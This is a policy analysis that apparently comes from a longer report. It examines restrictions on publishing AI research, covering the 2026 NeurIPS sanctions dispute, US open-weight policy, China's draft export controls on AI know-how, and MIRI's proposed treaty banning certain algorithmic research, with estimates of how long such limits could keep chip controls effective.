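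Finally, the example assumes that B keeps publishing whatever A does. Suppose instead that B's laboratories shared results only with one another. Each of A's firms would then hold 60, its own 20 plus half of the other 80, while B would still hold 70. Even if A's firms pooled everything, they would lead by only 10. Most of the advantage of restricting unilaterally therefore depends on the rival continuing to publish.

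### The NeurIPS sanctions dispute

Chinese scientific bodies have already reacted quickly to an American restriction. According to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, added a rule to their handbook on 23 March 2026 stating that US law required them to reject papers from sanctioned institutions. The rule would have barred Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC (The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*). The list NeurIPS linked to also included the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk.

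The China Computer Federation called for a boycott of NeurIPS. The China Association for Science and Technology stopped funding researchers' travel to the conference and said it would no longer count NeurIPS papers when evaluating scientists. It accused the organisers of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges" (Yicai's *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*). Some Chinese scientists turned down invitations to help oversee peer review.

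NeurIPS reversed the rule after four days. In a statement on its website, NeurIPS (2026) apologised and said it had linked to a government search tool covering far more restrictions than the conference had to follow, which it blamed on a miscommunication with its lawyers. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reported in April that NeurIPS had meant to apply only a list aimed at drug traffickers and terrorist groups, and that the fallout was continuing.

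The rule would have made Chinese research only slightly harder to find, since researchers could still have posted their papers online, and it would not have kept any American discovery secret. It would have done more harm by reducing contact between researchers, which is how tacit knowledge spreads. China produced 41 of the 100 most-cited papers, so a conference that loses Chinese authors and reviewers also becomes less useful to Americans.

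### American policy on open models

Since 2025, the US government has mostly encouraged American companies to release open models. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended supporting open-source and open-weight AI, partly so that other countries would build on American models. A year later, the White House exempted open-weight models from its voluntary pre-release review. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* describes the decision as a setback for Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who wants mandatory reviews of both open and closed models. It adds that some officials had considered restricting open models.

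Industry pressure probably helped. In Nvidia's July 2026 letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the signatories argued that America's lead would depend on a strong open ecosystem rather than on any single frontier model. Nvidia has a commercial interest in open models because anyone who runs one needs chips.

So far the government has offered little besides encouragement. In August 2026 the White House published a list of 15 critical technologies that did not include open-weight AI (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*). On 1 September a House subcommittee passed a bill that would direct the Commerce Department to identify what keeps people from adopting American open models and to work with companies on those barriers (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026, *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee*). The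 full committee still had to consider the bill.

Congress has also investigated companies that use Chinese models. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026), the two House committees wrote to Anysphere and Airbnb in April 2026. They later wrote to the delivery company DoorDash. Their November report recommended chip controls and action against distillation, but also an American open-weight ecosystem. Uren considers the ecosystem the report's best idea, but he found its account of the security risks vague. DoorDash told the committees that it already treats the models' outputs as untrusted and checks the files before using them.

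The administration has not banned Chinese models. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reported in mid-October that officials had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the main export blacklist over distillation. Zhou also reported that the American response relied on technical defences, limits on government purchases and competition from American models. In November, Reuters reported that officials were considering a rule that would make American companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. The rule might embarrass some companies into switching, but it would not give them a cheaper American model.

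The Manhattan Institute proposes giving laboratories an antitrust exemption if they release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent tests of the risks. Hedlin likewise wants the government to make safer American open models a national priority. More American releases could win back users, and regular safety testing would give the public a better idea of what the models can do.

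But these proposals concern weights, while much of the argument about restricting publication concerns methods. Fist and colleagues point out that companies disclose very little about how they build even their open-weight models. So even if American policy succeeded in replacing Qwen with American models, American researchers could still be learning most of their new techniques from Chinese papers. They would then depend on Beijing to keep allowing publication, and Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Chinese officials are making clear they could stop the flow of open models.

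## China's 2026 draft export controls on AI know-how

Chinese officials would stop the export of open models through the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, which is older than any of those models. Companies may not export technologies listed as prohibited, need a licence for those listed as restricted, and can export everything else once they have registered the contract. On 16 October 2026 two ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the catalogue. The draft covers training methods as well as model weights, so it would turn some algorithmic know-how into a controlled export. The American rule on model weights mostly did not cover training methods.

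### From TikTok to Manus

The government first issued the catalogue in 2001 and revised it in 2008, 2020 and 2023, according to China's Ministry of Commerce (2025). The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Beijing added AI algorithms in 2020 in response to the first Trump administration's threat to ban TikTok unless the app sold its US assets to an American company. The new entry covered personalised recommendation, the technology that picks each user's next video, so an American buyer could no longer acquire TikTok's recommendation system without Beijing's consent.

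Most later additions concerned industries in which China dominates world production. ChinaTalk (2026) gives rare earths, magnets and battery materials as the main examples. Xinhua's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls* (2025) reports that the July 2025 revision added a method of making battery cathodes to the restricted list and dropped some architectural technologies.

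Some AI companies moved abroad and took their know-how with them. *China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management*, a commentary in the state newspaper Global Times, describes a leading Chinese AI video company that closed its Shenzhen entity and moved its whole team and technology to the United States. The commentary attributes the move to American investment restrictions, which led some US funds to make their Chinese portfolio companies relocate.

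Manus, a Chinese start-up that builds AI agents, had already moved to Singapore when Meta signed a deal to buy it in December 2025. ChinaTalk reports that the Ministry of Commerce reviewed the purchase, and that a security review led by the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, resulted in the deal being reversed. The officials used their power to review investments. The draft would let them apply export law to such a deal, wherever the company was registered.

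The ministry consulted the industry before publishing the draft. In official answers reprinted by the technology site IThome (2026), its spokesperson said that research institutes and industry bodies had assessed the plan and that officials had listened to the main companies. This may explain the draft's many exemptions for the ways Chinese AI companies do business.

### What Announcement 48 covers

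The official text, Announcement 48 of 2026 from the Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology, proposes 40 additions, of which 23 are in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. An annex contains the detailed criteria. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Beijing law firm, counts six of the AI entries as prohibited and 17 as restricted.

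The prohibitions mostly concern state security. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists AI systems that write and disguise malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, and high-performance agents for use in defence or core government systems. Another prohibition covers models trained on China's "core data", its most sensitive legal category, and then offered as a service. Models trained on "important data", a broader category, would need a licence unless the data are lawfully public or make up no more than 0.1% of the total. Developers using the 0.1% exception would also have to show that the data had not substantially improved the model's knowledge of core technology in the field and that the model's answers did not reproduce the data. Both rules on training data apply to a model's weights even if the original data never leave China.

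For algorithmic know-how, the most important entry is the one on the core technology of large models. It covers weights, key checkpoints (saved states from partway through training), underlying source code, architecture design, and techniques for optimising training and speeding up the finished model. A licence is necessary if the model meets any one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP
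- it has at least two trillion parameters
- it ranks among the world's top ten in public evaluations.

The Straits Times describes these tests as applying to models trained on important data. ChinaTalk and Jincheng Tongda & Neal, which both went through the draft entry by entry, treat training on important data and model size as separate grounds for control. The difference matters because, on the newspaper's reading, a company could escape the rule by keeping important data out of its training set.

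The restricted list also covers hardware knowledge. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (Global Times, 2026) mentions the design of stacked AI chips, and ChinaTalk includes memory chips and computing clusters. China is trying to overcome American chip controls in these fields, so it has reason to protect what its engineers learn.

### A compute threshold in a rule about knowledge

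According to ChinaTalk, which cites Epoch AI, the largest Chinese training runs took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the threshold. As of 20 October, no Chinese company was thought to have released a model above the threshold, so the compute test seems to control nothing that China has published so far.

Chinese training runs may not reach 10²⁶ FLOP for some time. If their compute grew at the worldwide rate of about fivefold a year, they would reach it in late 2027. DeepSeek's pre-training compute has grown more slowly, roughly tripling between V3 in December 2024 and V4-Pro in spring 2026. At that pace, a fivefold increase takes about two years.

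Better algorithms weaken the test further. If efficiency triples every year, a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP today achieves as much as a run of 10²⁶ did about 18 months ago. If it rises tenfold a year, the gap is about eight months. The know-how that the draft is supposed to protect could therefore let a Chinese laboratory match American models that passed the threshold in 2025 while staying well below it.

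The ministry probably borrowed the number. It says it took account of international practice, and ChinaTalk traces the same figure to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the American rule on weights and a California law. The draft ties the methods to a model and measures the model. This is more practical than measuring the methods, because know-how has no unit of measurement and an official can't easily tell whether a few lines of training code are worth protecting.

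Under the draft, the same technique can be controlled at one company but not at another. Suppose two laboratories independently find the same way to stabilise training. One uses it in a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, the size of V4-Pro, and the other in a model with 2.4 trillion. If neither publishes the method and neither model ranks in a top ten, only the second laboratory needs a licence to share it abroad.

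The parameter test matters more in practice. ChinaTalk, citing Epoch AI data, reports that four Chinese models exceed 2 trillion parameters: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

Chinese models can exceed the size limit long before the compute limit because they use mixture-of-experts designs. The name Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, for example, indicates a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, 95 billion of them active. If training compute per active parameter is the same as for DeepSeek's V3, the model needs about 640 billion FLOP per token. Training it on 33 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek did with V4-Pro, would then take 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to Epoch AI's figure for the largest Chinese runs. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 156 trillion tokens. However, developers choose how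 large to make a model, and ChinaTalk expects that some might stay just under the size limit.

The top-ten test needs no revision as algorithms improve, because the list of leading models changes with the frontier, whereas fixed compute thresholds become obsolete. But the test is very vague. According to ChinaTalk, the draft does not specify which organisations' rankings count, and the evaluations can concern overall performance, specialised skills, worldwide usage, safety, training efficiency or other qualities, so a mediocre model could qualify because many people use it.

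Because the draft includes training efficiency, a small model could fall under the rule solely for being exceptionally efficient to train. This is the closest the draft comes to controlling algorithmic efficiency directly. Such a ranking normally comes after a model's release. If the company has published the weights by then, they are exempt, and the test can apply only to what the company kept back, such as the training code.

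### One model sent abroad in four ways

The draft treats a Chinese company differently depending on whether it gives its model away to foreign customers, licenses it privately, sells access to it, or runs it on its own servers overseas. The ministry's general test is whether restricted technology moves out of China. Using a model through an API (an interface for other software), a website, an app or an online subscription service does not count as a transfer, and neither does running a lightweight version on a phone or laptop.

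Separately, since 16 October exporters have had to register transfers of any of the 40 technologies, and must do so until the revised catalogue takes effect. Registration, which is not a licence, is required when a company sells the technology to a foreign party, licenses it for use abroad, or passes into foreign ownership or control, and in any other case the ministry specifies. Transfers that had started but not finished by 16 October must also be registered.

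The table applies both sets of rules to a model with 2.4 trillion parameters whose training used no sensitive data.

| Route | What leaves China | Now | If the draft becomes final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | Weights that anyone can download | Registration, judging by recent practice | Automatic licence |
| Private licence to a foreign company | Weights, and perhaps code, for one customer | Registration | Ordinary licence, which officials can refuse |
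| API from servers in China | Answers | None of the listed cases clearly applies | Outside the rule |
| The company's own cloud abroad | Weights, though customers see only answers | Unclear | Automatic licence |

In the second case, Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn that keeping the intellectual property does not avoid the controls, because the foreign customer still gains the ability to use the technology. The same applies to deployment on a customer's own machines abroad. In the last case, the company keeps control of the weights, but copying them to a foreign data centre is still an export. Akin notes that the ministry hasn't settled which activities need registration.

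The draft is stricter about showing a model to one foreign company than about showing it to the whole world. This makes sense mainly as economic policy. Open release wins users and developers for Chinese models, while a private licence could give one foreign competitor an advantage that Chinese companies would rather keep. The difference makes little sense as a security measure, since a hostile government can download an open model as easily as anyone else.

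Even when they publish their weights, most Chinese laboratories keep their training data, data-preparation software and training code private. Under the draft, a company could release its weights with an automatic licence but would still need an ordinary one to sell its training code to a partner in Singapore. Joint research that uses foreign resources would also qualify for an automatic licence, so a project with a foreign university might require little more than paperwork. The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases.

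The draft leaves open some ways for know-how to leave China. None of the listed cases mentions an engineer who remembers a training recipe and takes a job abroad. Because the draft exempts APIs, a foreign developer could also train a model on a Chinese model's answers, a practice called distillation, without this counting as an export. The US Commerce Department took the opposite approach in June 2026, when it treated a foreign national's access to two Claude models as requiring a licence. China's exemption protects the income of Chinese companies that sell access to their models, and it leaves those companies to prevent distillation through their own terms of service and filters.

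### Security, leverage or intellectual property

The ministry presents the draft as a safety measure. Its spokesperson said that the listed technologies could be used against infrastructure, defence and government systems, and that controlling them would help keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. This explains the prohibitions on malicious code reasonably well, but not why a company should need a licence to sell a general-purpose model abroad when it would get one automatically for giving the model away.

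Others regard the draft mainly as a source of bargaining power. ChinaTalk describes the catalogue as a set of dependencies that China can use as weapons, and the Taiwanese report *陸收緊AI大模型技術出口 反擊美國封鎖人工智慧晶片* (聯合新聞網) presents the draft as a counter to American chip controls. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura told The Straits Times that Beijing was signalling it would not "stand still" even as relations with the West steadied. The ministry denies that the draft targets any country.

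The timing fits the idea that Beijing wants the controls as leverage. In the same week, it tightened controls on drones, tunnel-boring machines and dredgers under separate rules for goods with military uses. From 29 December it will also require licences for some robots and for software used to train walking robots, according to UA.News' *China to restrict exports of robots and components from December 29* (2026). But AI models give Beijing less leverage than rare earths. A factory that loses its supply of magnets has to stop, whereas a company that has downloaded Kimi K3 can keep using it. Beijing could withhold only later models, and American ones would still be for sale, though at a higher price.

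The third explanation is that China wants to keep valuable technology from leaving with the companies that own it. ChinaTalk mainly attributes the entries on frontier models, chip design and clusters to this motive. It adds that Xi Jinping does not separate the motives, since he argued in 2020 that protecting intellectual property is itself a matter of national security. Analysts quoted in the Global Times report on the draft also spoke of preventing the outflow of core technologies.

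This explanation seems the strongest for the entry on large models. The registration rules cover the sale of technology, its licensing and a change of ownership, which are the ways a foreign company would acquire a laboratory's know-how, as with Manus. The exemptions protect the main ways Chinese companies already reach foreign users. But officials may have had more than one purpose across the 23 entries, and a licensing system built to keep companies at home could also serve as leverage later. In particular, officials could tighten the procedure for automatic licences during a dispute.

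### Reasons to publish early

The draft exempts public technology, which gives companies a reason to publish before it becomes final. ChinaTalk expects some laboratories to rush to release models that exceed the thresholds, much as American inventors could publish to escape a patent secrecy order. If many laboratories do the same, the rule will at first make more know-how public.

If officials grant automatic licences for open releases almost at once, as the ministry says they will, a laboratory gains little by publishing early. But companies that suspect approval could become slow or political have good reason to publish now. Publishing early doesn't help with models they have not trained yet, including the much larger ones Alibaba plans.

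The first evidence is mildly reassuring for open models. IThome reported on 23 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. Its source was a social media account run by the state broadcaster, which has an interest in showing that the system works. The report also covers just two prominent companies in the first week. A small start-up without a legal department might find registration harder, especially since exporters have to judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

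Registration will also show officials who is sending what to whom, even if they never refuse a licence. ChinaTalk found no earlier catalogue revision that imposed registration at the draft stage, and thinks officials want better data before deciding what to license. Exporters must state the recipient, the end use and the technology's secrecy grade on the form. The form also covers exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-source releases and code shared within a corporate group.

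The effect on open science is still hard to judge. The exemption for published papers protects researchers better than a born-secret rule would, because published information stays uncontrolled. But Akin says the ministry hasn't released all the details of the simplified procedures. A cautious lawyer could advise a laboratory to publish the weights, which have an explicit route, and hold back training code until the rules are clearer. Withholding the code would hurt American researchers who learn new methods from Chinese laboratories more than a delay in the weights would.

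### Status in December 2026

The draft was still not law in early December. The comment period ended on 15 November. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), a note published by the South Korean law firm on 1 December, says the final scope is still to be determined. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, also describes the additions as a proposal. Only the registration requirement is in force, and it covers all 40 technologies.

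At the pace of two past revisions, the final rule would come roughly between spring and autumn 2027. Xinhua's *China solicits public opinion on adjustment of tech export ban catalog* (2025) reported that the ministry opened a small revision for comment on 2 January 2025. The ministry finished that revision about six months later. A larger one took about a year, from late 2022 to December 2023.

The text could also change. Duan, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *因时而变*, a commentary from the law firm Han Kun, found that the ministry made further cuts to the 2022 draft before adopting it and, partly in response to industry comments, narrowed or clarified several new entries on advanced technologies. The top-ten test is the most obvious candidate for similar changes, because a company can't plan for a licence that depends on somebody else's ranking. Laboratories that now build models of around a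 trillion parameters may well have passed two trillion by the time the rule is final, and the entry would then cover much more of the Chinese industry than it would today.

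## Proposals to limit algorithmic research by international agreement

China's draft and the American rules try to keep one country's know-how from reaching others. Some authors instead want governments to agree that nobody should develop certain know-how. The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a treaty text that MIRI's Technical Governance Team published in November 2025. The team thinks that building superintelligence, meaning AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, could plausibly lead to human extinction. It wants to halt progress towards superintelligence until that risk is under control, possibly for decades.

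The earlier *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a moratorium on dangerous AI development. MIRI's draft also prohibits some research, because the team expects a limit on compute alone to stop working.

### Why chip limits would need research limits

MIRI's draft would let anyone own up to 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, without supervision. Larger clusters would have to be in monitored facilities. If the compute needed to reach a given ability falls 3× a year, the unsupervised limit must also fall 3× a year to give the same assurance. The limit would be about five chips after one year and one chip after two and a half years. At 60× a year, the highest rate Barnett cites in *The Closing Window*, it would be one chip after eight months. Eventually governments would have to monitor consumer computers, which MIRI's team considers morally undesirable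 and perhaps impossible.

Progress can also come in jumps. The draft cites an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of average progress. A similar discovery could make the limits obsolete with little warning, as could a new approach to AI that needs far less compute than neural networks.

Another danger is distributed training, which spreads one training run over many sites. If it improves enough, someone could train a dangerous model on several small clusters that are each legal. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a competent adversary might evade detection by the providers. Companies and smaller groups continue to publish research on distributed training.

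Barnett considers continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, but thinks governments could still undo failures such as a loss of trust in chip monitoring. He recommends acting early because nobody can know in advance which discovery would make restraint infeasible.

Some people outside MIRI also doubt that hardware limits are enough. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that such limits can't prevent all the gains from better algorithms, but they call for oversight that anticipates and perhaps guides research rather than a ban. The campaign group ControlAI argues in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* that a ban on new data centres constrains only one part of the path to superintelligence, and that companies could build abroad. The group wants governments to prohibit superintelligence itself.

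A research ban would not stop people from improving existing models with methods that are already public. Ansari notes that fine-tuning a finished model typically takes less than 1% of its pre-training compute, and that letting a model reason for longer can make it more capable with no further training.

The argument also depends on how much assurance a government wants. Someone who wants six months to repair software before a new model's abilities spread can rely on chip controls, because little progress happens in that time. Barnett says his measures are less useful to governments that accept much less assurance.

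### What the draft would restrict

MIRI's draft combines the research ban with limits on training.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval by American and Chinese inspectors, approved methods only |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of existing models with more than 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
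| Owning a cluster larger than 16 H100s | Only in a declared and monitored facility |

The team chose these numbers to work together. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴. DeepSeek's V3, which took more than 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, would have been illegal.

The draft restricts research that would materially advance towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. It lists:

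- better methods of training general-purpose AI that would significantly increase its abilities or dramatically reduce the compute it needs
- methods of training outside monitored facilities or evading the thresholds
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

An international body would sort this work into controlled research, which governments would monitor, and prohibited research, which they would have to stop. States could not fund, host, publish or teach prohibited research. In its commentary, the team also proposes covering better ways of running trained models, although the list mentions only training methods and chips.

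Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling, would remain legal, provided it did not advance general abilities. People could also keep using existing models. The international body could allow larger training runs for purposes it considered safe, such as self-driving cars or medical technology.

The Coalition Technical Body would have a division for research controls with a representative from every member state. Its director-general could immediately change the boundaries of restricted research in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless an Executive Council approved it. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, and either could veto any decision. Other countries would therefore have little say over what their own universities could study.

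The technical body would also keep a list of approved training methods, and any run above 10²² FLOP could use only those. This is probably the most practical part of the draft, because inspectors would compare the submitted code with a list, which is much easier than judging whether an idea brings superintelligence closer. But the list wouldn't stop anyone from inventing a method in small experiments. The original Transformer experiments used 250 times less compute than the 10²² FLOP threshold.

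### How inspectors would look for forbidden research

Each country would set up an agency to advise researchers, punish violations and receive reports of accidental discoveries. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics and place auditors in companies that could easily resume that work. The technical body could also track where such researchers work. The draft cites the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep Soviet weapons scientists employed on peaceful work, as a model for paying people not to defect.

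Monitoring researchers is feasible only because few of them matter to frontier research. A MIRI team estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, while about 70,000 people attend the top conferences. Monitoring the companies' staff would be a large administrative task, and extending it to conference attendees would affect much of academic AI.

People inside a secret project could report it. The draft would void confidentiality agreements that prevented them from doing so, protect their relatives and require countries to offer them asylum. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) also suggests paying them. It cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010.

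Any member could request an inspection of a suspected site, and the host would have 24 hours to admit the inspectors. But the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the draft takes as its model, gives the inspected state no right to refuse, though Scher notes that no member has ever used the procedure. MIRI's team relies instead on American and Chinese intelligence agencies to monitor each other's countries.

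Scher lists 28 ways to verify or support a research ban. For known companies, he favours automated checks, such as software that scans all research code and reports to inspectors only whether it breaks the rules. He also recommends checking the code of training runs on monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods. This could catch a team that made a discovery in secret, since the team would want a large cluster to exploit the discovery.

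Countries that broke the agreement would face sanctions first. As a last resort, the draft allows cyberattacks and military strikes on AI facilities, including those of countries that never signed. A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters.

### Slowing research without banning topics

Other proposals from 2026 would limit the pace of AI research done by AI systems, without banning any topic. Companies would shift some of their effort to other work, or would have to give notice of what they were doing. Researchers could still study and publish better training methods, but companies would put fewer resources into finding more of them.

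Pacing rules are easier to define and check because they apply to staff and compute, which companies probably already track. But efficiency would keep improving, though more slowly, so chip thresholds would still become obsolete. A slowdown at a few companies also wouldn't stop others from publishing.

One approach could follow the other. MIRI's team sketches a path to its agreement, starting with a hotline, notice of large training runs and confidential annual reports that leave out algorithms. Limits on training and research would come later. MIRI's research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, similarly favours first building the legal and technical means to stop, which it calls an "Off Switch", and halting frontier work later.

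However, automated research makes the order important. Scher argues that once AI systems can do the research, a secret project will need only compute, not experts who might report it. He therefore wants to stop anyone from developing such systems, for example by limiting computer code to 5% of a model's training data. Under a pacing rule, by contrast, companies are expected to build them and use them with restraint.

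### Objections and replies

The most damaging objection is that algorithmic research needs little hardware. About half of the innovations that Barnett studied needed fewer than eight H100s, half the number that the draft lets anyone own unsupervised. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of that size. He replies that researchers eventually need more chips to test their ideas at scale, which makes them easier to detect. He also expects the threat of prison, the stigma and the loss of investment to cut effort on frontier research to 1–10% of its earlier level, though he calls this figure speculative.

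These replies work better against academics and companies than against governments. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. According to the draft, intelligence agencies can probably find a site with 10,000 H100s, but it is unclear whether they can find one with 1,000, and finding one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. At the chip speed the draft assumes, 1,000 H100s would reach the prohibited 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days, and 100 would take about four months. A state could therefore invent a method and use it at a prohibited scale on a site that inspectors might never find.

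Critics could also say that the ban would reach ordinary science. MIRI's team expects negligible damage outside AI but accepts that the rules may have to be "somewhat broad within AI". The draft covers methods that "dramatically reduce" compute needs, and a researcher often can't know whether a method does so before testing it. *Article VIII*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is much broader. It restricts any improvement to the methods behind frontier models that makes AI more efficient to develop or use, and all research into AI other than machine learning. A better way to shrink a frontier model to run on a phone would probably be restricted.

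Scher leaves open which research to ban. He proposes that researchers at high-risk organisations register their plans in advance, but concedes that the effects of research are inherently difficult to predict. In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, he also acknowledged that benign AI work is hard to distinguish from dangerous work.

The draft cites the 1975 Asilomar conference as evidence that scientists may accept limits. Biologists there agreed on guidelines that ruled out certain experiments with recombinant DNA, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. They could name the organisms and genes they were worried about, but nobody has a comparable list of dangerous training methods. The draft's list of approved methods avoids this problem only for larger training runs.

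Monitoring researchers would restrict their liberty. Besides interviews, Scher's list includes monitoring software on work devices, secure rooms without personal phones, sting operations and lie detectors, which he admits have not been scientifically shown to be reliable for screening. He warns that governments could misuse such measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. American courts might also strike down a ban on publishing.

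MIRI's team replies that the present course is a greater threat to freedom, because a private company that built a controllable superintelligence could give one to ten people unrivalled power. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that states already ban dangerous technologies and that nuclear arms treaties did not lead to totalitarianism. The comparison with arms treaties is weak because they apply mostly to governments and a few military suppliers, while a research ban would apply to people who write software for a living. The team's reply will also persuade only people who think superintelligence may come soon. Scher prefers automated checks that call in a human only when they find something. These would be less intrusive, but someone would have to make sure that governments kept to them.

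Countries that stay out or cheat could also gain an advantage. According to Inside Telecom's *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea*, opponents of a ban on superintelligence argue that it would be unenforceable and would drive research underground or to less trustworthy states. MIRI's team partly agrees and estimates that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement would last a couple of years before somebody else did.

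The team's answer is to include every country and deny chips to those that refuse. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that leaders who expected their own children to die would sincerely keep to a treaty and help to enforce it. That may be true of leaders who are convinced of the danger. But a leader who thought the risk was 1%, and that a rival might be cheating, would have a strong reason to run a small secret programme as insurance, because the better methods it found would be most useful if the agreement collapsed.

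### How much time a limit could buy

A research limit could work only if several conditions held at once. Governments would have to find nearly all large clusters, including military ones. The United States and China would both have to fear superintelligence more than they wanted to lead in AI, and MIRI's team says neither was concerned enough in 2025. Officials would need a definition that researchers could follow. The agreement would also have to start before AI systems can do most research on their own. This last condition may fail first, because by OpenAI's figures its AI agents already do more work than its staff.

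MIRI's figures allow a rough estimate of how long such a limit could prolong chip controls. Suppose compute needs fall by a factor *r* each year, and a research limit reduces the speed of progress to a fraction *s* of normal, so that they fall only by a factor of *r*ˢ. The unsupervised limit then falls from 16 chips to one after

*t* = ln 16 / (*s* ln *r*) years

At half speed, for example, a fall of 3× a year becomes 1.7×.

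| Normal fall in compute needs | No research limit | Half speed | A third of the speed | A tenth of the speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | 2.5 years | 5.0 years | 7.6 years | 25 years |
| 10× a year | 1.2 years | 2.4 years | 3.6 years | 12 years |
| 60× a year | 0.7 years | 1.4 years | 2.0 years | 6.8 years |

Scher's estimate of 1% to 10% is for research effort. Progress would probably fall less, because a smaller field duplicates less work. If progress falls with the square root of effort, his range corresponds to the last two columns. A research limit would then keep chip controls useful for roughly 8 to 25 years instead of two and a half at the slowest rate, and for 2 to 7 years instead of eight months at the fastest. The square root relationship is only an assumption. Covert researchers could be slowed further because they would lack large clusters for testing.

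The estimates leave out the margin in the thresholds, which MIRI's team set low to allow for some progress. Reaching a single chip would therefore not by itself mean that someone could train a dangerous model on it. The estimates also assume steady progress, which is the less realistic of the two simplifications. If compute needs were falling at a third of the normal 3× rate, one unexpected discovery as large as the Transformer would use up more than five of the 7.6 years.
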